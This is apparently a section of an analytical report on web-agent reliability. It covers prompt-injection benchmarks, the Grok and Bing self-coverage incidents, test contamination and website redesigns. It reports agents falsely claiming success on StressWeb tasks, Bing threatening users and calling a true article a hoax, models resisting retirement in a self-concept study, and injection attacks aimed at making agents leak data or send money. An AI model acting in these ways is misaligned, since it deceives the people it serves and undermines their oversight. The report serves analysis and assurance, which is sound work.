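Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection benchmark is one of the few published tests that run the same attacks against different companies' models. It grew out of a public competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff of OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and the British and American government institutes that test AI. Participants tried to make agents do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or sending money. The version in the July card has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which the organisers selected because they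 worked on several models. The scenarios cover coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen, so the results are only indirect evidence about browsing.

The benchmark's main figure is the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within 15 attempts.

| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
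| Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

An attacker was ten times as likely to break GPT-5.6 Sol as Opus 5. A single attempt on Sol worked 3.1% of the time, a higher success rate than fifteen attempts achieved on Opus 5. The Claude models ran without additional safeguards, while the others ran as their developers offer them to the public, possibly with safeguards, so this known difference in conditions would favour Anthropic's rivals if it favoured anyone. The table omits Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro because the contestants had attacked it directly, which made the resulting attacks unusually effective against it.

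That exclusion shows, on a small scale, the advantage of moving second, and so does the benchmark's next edition. For the September card, Gray Swan used 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, drawing on newer competitions. The attack success rate against Opus 5 within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%. Fable 5.1 had the lowest rate, 1.0%. The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2%, and most of the rest fell between 24% and 53%. Anthropic ranked first both times, but Opus 5's lead over its nearest outside rival shrank from eightfold to about twofold. A buyer can reasonably use such a benchmark to choose between models, but the percentages go out of date as attackers learn.

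Attack success rates have also fallen a long way. On an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The attacks were different, so these figures can't be compared directly with the 2026 ones. The rate rose so much with repeated attempts that it means little unless the number of attempts is given.

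### Whether anyone can solve the problem

In December 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* treats Anthropic's result of zero successful attacks as a big deal because of that acknowledgment. The two are compatible, because OpenAI's statement is about whether some working attack will always exist, while Anthropic's result measures how often a particular collection of attacks worked. No number of failed attacks can prove that the next one will fail, but a problem that nobody can fully solve may still become rare enough to live with, as card fraud has for most shoppers.

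A design that prevented page text from ever acting as an instruction, the equivalent of parameterised queries, would count against OpenAI's view, but David C doubted that language models allow one. Anthropic's training and its two checks make a successful attack less likely, but each depends on a judgement that an attacker can study and try to fool.

A company that runs a booking agent on Opus 5 could still cite the July result in its assurance case, stating that professional attackers failed in all 129 scenarios with auto mode on and that the rate for attacks of that kind is probably below 2.3%. It would have to name the model version and the date, since new models arrive within months. By November, when *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed the next system card, Fable 5.1 already had a successor. The company could not claim that a passport number is safe from any future attack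 written into a hotel review. If even a small chance of leaking the number is too much, the company needs a limit that holds when the model and both checks fail, such as never giving the agent the number.

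## Grok 4 and the web pages about Grok

People write prompt injections to change what an agent does. News stories, jokes and complaints about a model can also change its behavior if it finds them while searching the web, even though the people who wrote them did not intend this. The best-known example is Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok mostly answers questions rather than carrying out tasks such as booking hotels, but it searches the web and the social network X as it works, so pages enter its context just as they enter a browsing agent's.

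### July 2025

Grok's X account, @grok, replies to users' posts. Late on 7 July 2025, xAI updated code upstream of the model behind that account. The next day, @grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI paused the replies that evening, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

xAI blamed lines in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation. The independent researcher Simon Willison (2025) reprinted its explanation. One line told the model to reply like a human, and another to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. The model therefore followed the earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones. xAI stressed that the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

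Grok 4 replaced Grok 3 on 9 July, and PolitiFact says xAI had planned the release before the incident. Users soon noticed that Grok 4 looked up Musk's views before giving an opinion. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes asking it for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Grok wrote in its visible reasoning that it has no personal opinions, then searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own past statements and answered "Palestine".

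On 13 July people began asking Grok for its surname. TechIssuesToday (2025) reported on a recording by user Riley Goodside in which Grok 4 Heavy, the $300-a-month version, answered "Hitler" in all five chats. Other users got "Smith", "4" or "none".

xAI explained both behaviours on 15 July. Grok 4 had no surname, so it searched the internet, where it found the viral meme about "MechaHitler". Asked what it thought, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that it was xAI's model, and searched for what xAI or Musk had said so as to align itself with the company.

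xAI added two instructions to the system prompt, which Willison (2025) copied from its public code. One requires answers to come from independent analysis, not from the stated beliefs of past Grok, Musk or xAI. The other concerns questions about Grok's identity, behaviour or preferences. For these, "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted", and the model should rely on its own knowledge and avoid searching. xAI later added that this applies even when a user asks for a search. An earlier note in the prompt, reported in The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), promised a fix to the model itself.

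### What outsiders could check

The searches for Musk's views are well established, because Grok 4 displayed its search queries and several people repeated the test. *Grok searches for Elon Musk's opinion before answering tough questions* reports that 54 of the 64 citations in one answer on Israel and Palestine were about Musk. The news agency AFP found that Grok 4 consulted Musk's posts about colonising Mars but did not cite Musk in most cases (*Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*, eNCA).

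Grok's response also depended on the wording of the question. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok ran five searches and produced a long comparison of the arguments.

It was harder to find out why. Willison got Grok to print its system prompt, which did not mention Musk, and guessed that the model had connected its own name with xAI and xAI with its owner. xAI gave a similar explanation four days later. But the prompts xAI published were not a full record. Willison (2025) points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that a line xAI blamed for the 8 July posts appeared nowhere in the published prompts' history.

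The main evidence for the surname explanation is xAI's own statement. The timing is consistent with it, since Grok 4 came out a day after the antisemitic posts, too late for its training data to include many of them. However, TechIssuesToday also saw screenshots of other models, and of an earlier Grok, giving the same surname. Those may have been jokes or the results of similar searches, but another cause is possible. The Heavy version did not show enough of its reasoning to confirm why it gave that surname.

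Even asking the model for its instructions could mislead a tester. One user persuaded Grok 4 Heavy to print what looked like its system prompt, but Willison noted that the model might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt by searching the web. In that case, the tester would be reading text from a web page about a different version of Grok.

### How coverage feeds back

The surname case suggests a feedback loop. A model produces something strange, and people post about it. Someone then asks the model a question about itself that it can't answer from its training data. The model searches the web and finds those posts, which shape its reply. If that reply is also strange, people post about it.

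Some evidence suggests that this loop repeated. A screenshot relayed by TechIssuesToday showed Grok's reasoning citing recent posts on X in which Grok 4 Heavy gave "Hitler" as its surname. By then the model was retrieving reports of its own surname answers as well as the older meme. The user who posted the screenshot thought that a flood of such posts heavily influenced the result, which would mean that anyone could start the loop on purpose.

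People also report answers selectively. A user who got the answer "none" had little reason to post it, while the answer "Hitler" made the news. A model that searches for information about itself therefore finds a sample weighted towards its worst or oddest outputs.

The loop depends on the model deciding to search. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) tested that decision in five commercial models, using questions their training data probably answered and questions about news published after their training. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90 to 92% of the news questions but on only 2 of 200 of the others. Searching for what the training data lacks is usually sensible, but Grok's surname is missing because Grok has none, and that is the only true answer a search could find. The decision also depended partly on a question's wording, which is consistent with the different results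 of asking what "you" and what "one" should support.

Tests before Grok 4's release could not have included posts about the model's surname, because those posts appeared only after people had used it. A test on the live web on 7 July would also have missed the MechaHitler meme. A developer could catch such pages by testing again after release. Before release, the developer could write mock news stories about the new model, some flattering and some damning, and put them in its search results. This would show how readily the model adopts what it reads about itself, although the real coverage might take a form that nobody imagined.

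Grok 4 also inherited a reputation from Grok 3, because the two models shared a name and most posts and headlines said only "Grok". Grok 4 had not written the posts of 8 July, and according to xAI the fault was not in Grok 3's weights. The developer of a browsing agent has the same problem whenever it replaces a model and keeps the product name, since searches for the new model will still return pages about the old model's failures.

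Training may affect whether a model treats its predecessor as itself. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open models on short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to. The dialogues stated no preferences or goals. Models taught that "I" means their whole model family became 27 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal to retire that family, and less likely to resist changes to anything else. Hao and Ho did not test whether such a model would also read a news story about an older model in its family as being about itself, but their result makes this reasonable to check.

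### Bing in February 2023

Microsoft's Bing chatbot encountered press coverage of itself more than two years earlier. Soon after Microsoft opened it to early testers, a Stanford student used a prompt injection to reveal its hidden instructions, and the technology site Ars Technica reported this. *AI-powered Bing Chat loses its mind when fed Ars Technica article* (Edwards, 2023) reports that when users gave Bing the article, it replied that the article was a hoax by someone who wanted to harm it or its service. *Bing Chat AI gives irrelevant replies to ArsTechnica Article* (Tech Newsday, 2023) adds that when a user pressed the point, Bing accused the publication of having a history of spreading misinformation.

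Edwards's report was now another page that Bing could find. Harrison Dupré reports in *Bing AI Flies Into Unhinged Rage at Journalist* that Bing then called Edwards "the culprit and the enemy". Bing also searched users' Twitter feeds and threatened people who had tweeted about their attempts to uncover its secrets, according to *Bing Unbound*.

Grok 4 apparently treated a joke about itself as fact, while Bing rejected a true report. A language model can make either error because it can't reliably check a page about its own past. It has no record of its other conversations unless its developer supplies one.

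A chatbot can make the same kind of mistake about a rival. In March 2023, Bing was telling users that Google had shut down its Bard chatbot. Willison (2023) traced the claim to a news article about a tweet in which Bard itself had said so, citing a joke on the forum Hacker News. Bing's error was about another chatbot, so it did not require confusion about its own identity. Some of what happened to Grok may likewise have come from accepting search results too readily, on a topic that people often joke about online.

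### Published test answers

Web pages about tests also accumulate because of AI models. Researchers publish questions and answers for testing AI systems, and an agent with a search tool may then find the answers while taking the test. Publishing a test can therefore make its scores out of date, as changes to websites can.

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, measured how often search agents retrieve copies of a test while searching for answers to its questions. They ran three of Perplexity's agents on three tests and logged the address of every page the agents retrieved. If an address pointed to a copy of the test on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets, they counted the question as contaminated. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, each agent retrieved such a copy for about 3.4% of questions. The rates were about 1%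 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and 1.9 to 4.2% on GPQA, a science test.

The agents scored higher on the contaminated questions from Humanity's Last Exam than on the rest, but those questions might have been easier. Han and colleagues therefore ran the contaminated questions again with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. Even if that means 15 percentage points, the score on the whole exam would fall by only about half a point, because the contaminated questions make up 3.4% of it. That difference hardly matters to most users, though it could put one leading model ahead of another with a nearly equal score.

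The address check has limits. It missed copies on other sites, and the agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their search tools could not read the site's previews. When Han and colleagues restricted the search to pages from before each test's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA dropped. The later pages had evidently helped, but some may have been legitimate sources.

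Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, checked the text of the pages as well as their addresses. They gave six medical tests to Tongyi Deep Research, an open research agent, and used another model to judge whether a retrieved page contained the answer. On MedMCQA, an older and widely copied test, the agent retrieved pages containing the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. Before it retrieved such a page, 19% of its provisional answers were correct, and one step later 79% were. Wang and colleagues estimated that this inflated overall scores by up to 4%.

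They also tested Google's Gemini Deep Research on 100 questions from another test, MedQA. For 60 of them, it visited a page that contained both the question and the answer. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks can have had little effect on its score. For those 60 questions, the test still cannot show whether the agent worked out the answer or copied it.

Limiting an agent to curated sources does not eliminate leaks of test answers. Valyu, an agent that appears to search curated collections such as the medical database PubMed, encountered none of the MedQA answers. But its leak rate was 78% on PubMedQA, a test drawn from PubMed articles.

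The studies of test answers are much stronger evidence than the Grok and Bing cases, because they count events over hundreds or thousands of questions, and Han and colleagues also removed the suspect pages to see what changed. Similar leaks could affect safety tests. If a developer publishes a test scenario along with the behaviour it wants, a later agent might find that page during the test and pass because of it. An assurance case that cites scores from tests run on the live web should therefore include a log of the pages the agent read.

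### Experiments on what models read about themselves

The evidence that coverage of a model changes its behavior is mostly anecdotal. It consists of screenshots, a few repeated prompts and xAI's explanation. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given a model different stories about itself at inference time and measured its behavior.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch, varying the stories about AI in the training data. They then gave the models scenarios with a choice between an acceptable action and a harmful one, such as deceiving their developers. The baseline model chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Adding documents about badly behaved AI raised this to 51%, and adding documents about well-behaved AI cut it to 9%.

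The bad examples had a weak effect. It disappeared on scenarios that the added documents had not covered, and after further training, the model trained on the bad examples was less prone to harmful choices than the ordinary model. The good examples had a larger and more lasting effect. The study shows that text about AI can shape a model, but it gives little support to the idea that bad press alone makes a model behave badly. It also does not measure how a finished model responds to a page it reads.

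*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured how 12 finished models behaved in nine tests, covering behaviour such as giving way to a user's pressure, and asked each model to predict its own results. When the models saw only a description of the situation, the correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.19 when they also saw a record of their own measured behaviour in other situations. This shows that a model can learn something from accurate reports about itself, but the study did not test whether reading the record changed the model's behaviour.

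The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could edit search results before they reach the model, as Cherep and colleagues did with shop pages, and change only the model's name in a news story. If the model's behavior changed only when the story named it, identity would matter. The Grok case would be another example of a model treating web content as true if a story about a rival changed its behavior just as much.

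### Telling a model to distrust the web about itself

xAI's new instructions attack the loop where it begins, at the decision to search. If the model obeys them, a joke about its surname never enters its context. The instruction against adopting the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or past Grok also seems to cost little, since people who want Musk's opinion can ask for it directly. xAI's statement gave no figures on how well the changes worked. Musk had complained three days earlier, in a post quoted by Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025), that hours of work on the system prompt had not overcome "garbage" in the underlying model.

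The instruction to distrust outside sources has a more serious drawback, because it also covers questions about Grok's behaviour. Suppose a user asks whether @grok praised Hitler on 8 July 2025. It did, and reputable news organisations reported it. The model is unlikely to have learned this in training, and the prompt instructs it to avoid searching and to distrust what it finds. A model that followed the prompt would have to say that it does not know, or give a wrong answer. Bing called a true article a hoax, and an instruction like xAI's makes that kind of error more likely.

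"Trust your own knowledge" is also weak advice for a model describing its own conduct. Blandfort and Pawar found almost no relationship between models' unaided predictions of their own behaviour and what they did. On harmful behaviours, the models rated themselves more favourably than AI agents in general. When a model and a separate model both read the record of the first model's behaviour, the separate model predicted the results better (a correlation of 0.28 against 0.19). Outside reports can be malicious or silly, but they are often the only good source on what a model has done.

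A narrower fix would handle each kind of question separately. The developer can put the model's name, version and maker in the system prompt, and state there that it has no surname. For questions about its opinions, the model can use its own analysis, as xAI's other instruction requires. For questions about past behaviour, the model could search and report what it finds with the date, the source and the version concerned, without treating those findings as a description of how it should behave. This relies on the model's judgement and would sometimes fail.

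If researchers discover that the company's hotel-booking agent leaks passport numbers, their warning will probably appear on the web before it appears in any model's training data. An employee who asks the agent whether it is safe to enter a passport number needs that warning, but an agent given xAI's instruction would avoid looking for it. The company should send such warnings to its staff through a channel that does not depend on the agent.

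## Redesigned websites: the same tasks on six versions of a site

Websites change constantly for reasons unrelated to AI. A shop moves its search box, or a hotel site puts a pop-up in front of its calendar, and an agent that worked on the old pages has to work on the new ones. The effect of a redesign is hard to measure on the live web because stock, prices and news change along with the layout. Ishmam and Marino (2026) avoided this problem in *TimeWarp* by building three websites and changing only the interface.

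### Three sites, six versions each

The sites are an encyclopedia with articles from Simple English Wikipedia, a news site with articles from Wikinews, and a shop with about 1.18 million products from Amazon. Each site has six versions that show the same articles or products. Five imitate successive eras of web design, from the early web to today, and the sixth is plain and minimal.

Ishmam and Marino wrote 231 goals, such as finding the colour of a camera adapter or ordering the cheapest nuts in the shop. Each goal on each of the six versions counts as one task, for a total of 1,386. They used 128 of the goals for training and the other 103 for testing.

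A redesign can change the steps a task takes as well as the look of the page. The oldest version of the encyclopedia has its search box at the bottom of the page and finds only exact matches, while newer versions suggest articles as the user types. On the fifth version of the news site, an agent has to click an icon before it can type a search. The fifth version of the shop shows pop-up advertisements. Across the shop's versions, the average number of elements on a page that an agent can click or fill in ranges from 4.4 to 34.7.

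People completed 100 of the 103 test goals (97.1%) on every version. None of the redesigns made the tasks noticeably harder for them.

### What the redesigns did to small models

The models received each page either as text or as an image. The text was the page's code or its accessibility tree, an outline of its headings, links and buttons. The image was a plain screenshot or a marked screenshot, which had a label on each element the agent could use. The table gives the share of test goals that two of the models achieved on each version.

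| Model and set-up | 1 (oldest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (modern) | 6 (minimal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, marked screenshots | 2.6% | 4.5% | 7.8% | 21.4% | 14.2% | 21.0% |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, text outline | 20.7% | 22.0% | 24.6% | 27.5% | 19.4% | 23.9% |
| Qwen-3 4B, text outline, no extra training | 22.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% | 20.7% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| Same, trained on version 1 | 23.0% | 19.1% | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
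| Same, trained on version 5 | 13.6% | 18.8% | 15.5% | 16.8% | 20.1% | 17.8% |
| Same, trained on versions 1 to 5 | 31.7% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 31.3% | 31.0% | 29.7% |

With marked screenshots, Qwen-3 VL 8B succeeded eight times as often on the fourth version as on the first. With the text outline, its best and worst scores were only about 8 points apart. Some of that smaller gap is probably due to chance. Each score comes from three attempts at each of 103 goals, and even if a model were equally good on all six versions, random variation between runs could produce a gap of up to about 6 points on average. The gap of nearly 19 points with marked screenshots is far too large to be explained by that variation. Ishmam and Marino suggest that redesigns change a page's appearance more than its underlying code.

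Training Qwen-3 4B on the oldest version of the site raised its score there from 22.0% to 23.0% but lowered its score on the fifth version from 18.8% to 9.7%. A developer who tested the agent only on the oldest version would have seen a slight improvement and missed the drop.

Training on five versions raised the score to about 31% on all of them, and to 29.7% on the sixth, which the model had not seen. Variety probably helped, but the model also had about five times as many training examples. Ishmam and Marino found that, under their training method, scores rose roughly in line with the number of examples, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from variety.

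The changes are also much larger than most an agent would meet between its last test and its first day of use. The oldest version of the encyclopedia imitates Wikipedia as it was in 2001. The model trained on the first version lost 1 to 6 points with each step towards the fifth, which suggests that an ordinary redesign would lower its score by a few points. The old versions are reconstructions, made with help from coding agents and archived pages, and may differ in detail from the original sites.

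### Evidence on larger models

The models tested were small and open, with 4 to 12 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a model). They failed most of the tasks on every version of the site. Their results are a poor guide to how commercial agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would perform.

TimeWarp does contain some indirect evidence about a stronger model, GPT-5, which Ishmam and Marino used to produce the examples from which the small models learned. GPT-5 completed 757 of the 768 training tasks across all six versions, but people had refined a plan for each task, and the paper's outline of the method shows that GPT-5 also received the expected answer. The result shows that GPT-5 could operate all six interfaces when it knew what to do, but not how well it would have done without that help. The plans also worked well across the versions, even though the people refining them had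 used only one version of each site.

The advantage of text over images may not carry over to larger models. *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier results for GPT-5 on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live websites. GPT-5 scored 70.6% with a text outline and 90.6% with marked screenshots. The screenshot run allowed 100 steps per task instead of 30, which accounts for some of the difference. Neither run tested GPT-5 on redesigned sites, but TimeWarp alone is still not enough reason for a developer to switch from screenshots to text.

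In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested larger models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They used AI to build ten websites, checked them by hand, and wrote 149 tasks. They ran each task on a clean version of the site and under six kinds of disturbance. The score is the share of checkpoints that agents passed, such as reaching the right page or filling in a form correctly.

| Setting | What the agent meets | Average score of eight models |
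|---|---|---|
| Clean | A stable site | 54% |
| Code noise | Decoys and broken-up text in the page's code | 50% |
| Layout | Elements in odd sizes, angles and positions | 46% |
| Failed actions | Clicks and typing that fail at random, 35% of the time | 46% |
| Pop-ups | Windows that interrupt the task | 43% |
| Double click, with notice | Buttons that need two clicks, and text explaining this | 31% |
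| Double click, no notice | Buttons that need two clicks, with no explanation | 26% |

These models scored about 8 points lower with the altered layout and 28 points lower when buttons needed an unexplained double click. With the double click, Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 55.0% to 28.9% and GPT-5.2 fell from 55.5% to 23.4%. Computer science graduate students completed every task in every setting and needed less than one extra step to work out the double click.

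Few real sites would make such a change, so the 28 points show how large the effect can be rather than how large it is likely to be. The limit of 100 steps per task may also have lowered the scores. GPT-5.2 averaged 95.7 steps in the worst setting, and some of its runs might have succeeded with more steps. Still, a notice on the page explaining the new rule raised the average score by only 5 points, so a lack of information was not the agents' only problem.

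GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 date from late 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each released several newer models since. Current agents may cope much better with altered sites, but finding out would require repeating these tests on them.

### Reporting success after failing

Agents in StressWeb ended each task by declaring it done or failed, and Bai and colleagues compared those declarations with what had happened on the site. The agents overstated their success even on clean sites, and disturbances made this worse. In the most extreme case, they claimed 5.3 times as many successes as they had achieved, so more than four in five claims were false.

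For the company with the hotel-booking agent, a false report of a booking is worse than an agent that stops and asks for help, because an employee told that a room is booked has no reason to check until arriving at the hotel. Counting the bookings that the agent reports as complete is also an unreliable way to monitor it, since a redesign that breaks the booking process may barely change the count. The company would do better to check each report against the hotel's confirmation email and the charge on the payment card, since the agent writes neither.

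### Learned procedures that stop working

Some agents save procedures that worked so they do not have to plan the same task from scratch each time. Like the model, a saved procedure stays the same when the website changes.

In *SkillShift-Bench* (October 2026), Chen, Zhou and Li had agents learn procedures on one version or theme of a program and then attempt the same tasks on another. The benchmark has 355 tasks on GitLab, Magento and WordPress, which are programs for managing software projects, online shops and websites, respectively. The researchers ran the software on their own servers. The redesigns are more realistic than TimeWarp's because developers had made most of them for ordinary users.

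Agents using a learning method called ASI completed 53.65% of tasks on the original sites and 41.84% on the changed ones. Adding pop-ups that blocked the pages lowered success more than the redesign did, to 24.43% on the original sites and 15.79% on the changed ones. Agents using the three other learning methods also did worse on the changed sites.

Crashes in saved procedures can explain only a little of ASI's drop. On the changed sites, its agents called a saved procedure about once every ten tasks, and roughly 14% of those calls failed. That comes to one or two failed calls per hundred tasks, while completed tasks fell by about twelve per hundred. Some procedures may have run without an error but done the wrong thing. The agents may also have found fewer chances to use their saved procedures, or struggled with the new pages.

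Chen and colleagues also tested a remedy that doesn't change the saved procedures. Before each action, the agent considers a couple of options and checks which of them the current page allows. With GPT-5 mini, this helped agents get past pop-ups, raising success on the original sites with pop-ups from 26.7% to 33.2%. It made little difference on the redesigned sites without pop-ups, where success rose from 42.8% to 43.3%.

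Programmers have long had a similar problem with scripts that test websites. According to studies that Chen and colleagues cite, most of these scripts break because a button has moved or its label in the code has changed, not because the site has lost a function. A script that can't find its button usually stops with an error. An agent looks for another way to finish, so it is more useful than a script on a changed site, but its failures are harder to notice.

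### Why scores on live sites expire

Testing an agent on real websites would avoid the artificiality of these experiments, but the tasks go out of date as the sites change.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a collection published about two years earlier, in 2023. They found that 47% were invalid or had an outdated recorded solution. If tasks expire at a steady rate, roughly a quarter of those remaining expire each year. This is a crude estimate of how quickly a test on real sites goes out of date without maintenance. It overstates how many tasks become impossible, because an agent may still find a new route when the recorded one no longer works.

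Xue and colleagues' replacement, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 live sites. They promised to swap out tasks that stop working for others of similar difficulty. This keeps the test usable, but scores from after a swap will come from a slightly different test.

They also warned that some live scores had overstated agents' abilities from the start. Several developers had reported success rates near 90% on WebVoyager. Xue and colleagues built a very simple agent that typed a query into Google and opened a result, and it solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager's tasks but only 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. The best agent they tested on Online-Mind2Web, OpenAI's Operator, solved 61.3%, and four of the six agents solved about 30%. Part of the inflation came from WebVoyager's automatic marking. The model that marked agents' final answers often accepted false statements in them, so an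 agent that falsely reported success could mislead researchers as well as users.

Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) later tested Operator under stricter rules in *Emergence WebVoyager*. They first went through all 643 WebVoyager tasks by hand and found that more than 75 contained fixed dates, such as a request for a hotel in Bali from 1 to 4 January 2024. Agents can't find rooms for past dates, so later testers changed the dates, often without explaining how. The choice of new date matters because an agent may have to click through a calendar month by month, and a date further away takes more clicks.

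Testers had also dealt differently with tasks that no longer seemed to work. The developers of the agent Browser Use dropped 55 tasks as impossible, though Akkil and colleagues thought many of them were merely difficult. Another developer, Skyvern, changed a search for a five-star cookie recipe into a search for one with at least 4.5 stars, which is easier to find. Some testers counted a task as failed when a site required proof that the visitor was human, and others did not say how they handled this. Few reported which country they had tested from, although location can change what a site shows, as it does with the sports featured on ESPN's front page.

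The revised test has 535 tasks. A program sets the dates relative to the day of the test, for example 20 days ahead. Each task names the site the agent must use. Two people grade each result against written criteria. A person may step in to pass a check that the visitor is human, but the agent can't retry after its own mistake. Akkil and colleagues recommend running the whole test from a US IP address.

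Operator succeeded on 68.6% of these tasks, whereas OpenAI had reported 87% on WebVoyager. The researchers had replaced easy tasks with harder ones and tightened the marking, and the sites had changed too, so the gap doesn't show that Operator got worse or that OpenAI's figure was wrong. Most of the researchers also work at Emergence AI, which has its own web agent and so some interest in a low score for a rival. The comparison does show how much a headline figure depends on decisions about expired tasks, marking and retries that readers often can't see.

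The results for individual sites are more useful to someone deciding whether to deploy an agent. Operator succeeded on every task on Apple's site but on only about 35% on Booking.com. With 35 tasks per site, the Booking.com figure could easily be off by 15 points either way, but it is still far below the average. A company that wanted a hotel-booking agent would have learned little from the overall score of 68.6%, and even less from the 87% figure.

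A live score also depends on the whole set-up, not just the model. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 42.3% for GPT-5 on Online-Mind2Web with one agent program, while Yang and colleagues list 57.7% for GPT-5 with a different program. To make results comparable, the OSU NLP Group, which runs the test's own leaderboard, tells testers to start each task on the specified site and to use one particular model as the judge. These rules remove some differences between testers, but they can't restore the websites to how they were during an earlier test.

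Comparisons between agents stay valid longer when the agents are tested at about the same time. If a developer runs an old agent and a new one on the same live tasks in the same week, both encounter nearly the same web, so the difference in their results is evidence about the agents. Running the unchanged old agent again later shows how much the sites have changed. The developer has to keep the old agent to do this, which may be impossible if another company supplies the model and withdraws it.

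### Frozen copies, simulated sites and live sites

A tester gathering evidence for an assurance case can use stored copies of real pages, build or host a site, or use the live web, and each option supports a different claim.

| Test setting | What it can establish | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen copies | How agents compare on identical pages, as often as the tester likes | Pages and actions that nobody recorded, and all later changes |
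| Simulated or self-hosted sites | What a particular change does to an agent when all else stays the same | The variety of real sites, and changes that the tester did not think of |
| Live sites | Whether the agent worked on those sites, from that place and on that date | The cause of a failure, and whether the result still holds |

Frozen copies of websites make the most repeatable tests, but also the narrowest. The original Mind2Web stored parts of real websites, so an agent could follow only the recorded route and lost marks for choosing another that would have worked. The Internet Archive's copies have the same problem on a larger scale. Ishmam and Marino considered testing agents on them but found that any step to a page the archive had not saved ended in an error.

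Simulated sites let the agent explore and let the tester change one thing at a time. Without that control, no one could attribute the drops in TimeWarp to the interface. Simulated sites also let an agent do things that would be costly on the real web. TimeWarp's shop, for example, accepts orders and gives each a confirmation code. The revised WebVoyager, a live test, asks agents to find a hotel, where the original asked them to book one. Stopping there leaves the payment page untested, and that is where a mistake by the company's booking agent would cost the most.

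Six versions of three sites are expensive to build and still cover very little of the web. Akkil and colleagues point out that simulated sites often lack the awkward parts of real ones, such as elaborate date pickers, endlessly scrolling lists and frames that load another company's content. Live sites have all of these, along with checks that block automated visitors. Yang and colleagues explain that many recent live tests use a paid browser service to get past those checks. Scores from these tests may therefore overstate how well an agent would do for a user whose ordinary browser gets blocked. Agents in live tests can also find the answers through search, as the agents looking up exam questions did.

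Repeating a live test doesn't have to be expensive. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that, for its ten best set-ups, a run of all 300 Online-Mind2Web tasks cost between $171 and $1,610, and the cheapest run had the highest score. A hotel-booking company could afford to run a few dozen searches on its three sites every morning. The company would learn from a sudden drop in successful searches that a site had changed, but only after the change, and the agent might already have made some bad bookings overnight.

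All the tests of redesigns described here measure whether agents finish their tasks, but the booking agent's safety case claims that the agent will not give a passport number to anyone except the hotel. Suppose a redesigned site adds a travel insurer's form to the booking page, with a box for the passport number. An agent that fills in every box would give the insurer the number, and the tests would still count the completed booking as a success. To support its claim, the company would need to test the agent on simulated sites with such forms and check where each piece of data goes.

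## Gemini 3 and the wrong year: old knowledge in a changed world

On 17 November 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3, Andrej Karpathy tried it through early access. Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla, told the model that the year was 2025, and it refused to accept this. This happened because the world had changed since the model's training data ended, not because of an attack, a new page layout or a story about the model itself.

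*Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* reproduces Karpathy's account. Karpathy gave the model articles and images from 2025, and it answered that they were all fake. It argued that real Wikipedia entries were AI-generated, listed the "dead giveaways", and cited small details in Google Images thumbnails as further proof. Karpathy then noticed that the Google Search tool was off. With the tool on, the model searched the web and accepted the date.

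### What caused the failure

BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* attributes the error to the model having no training data from 2025 and no access to the web. Karpathy's account says the model may also have been an earlier version with a stale system prompt. On either account, a correct date and a working search tool should have fixed the problem.

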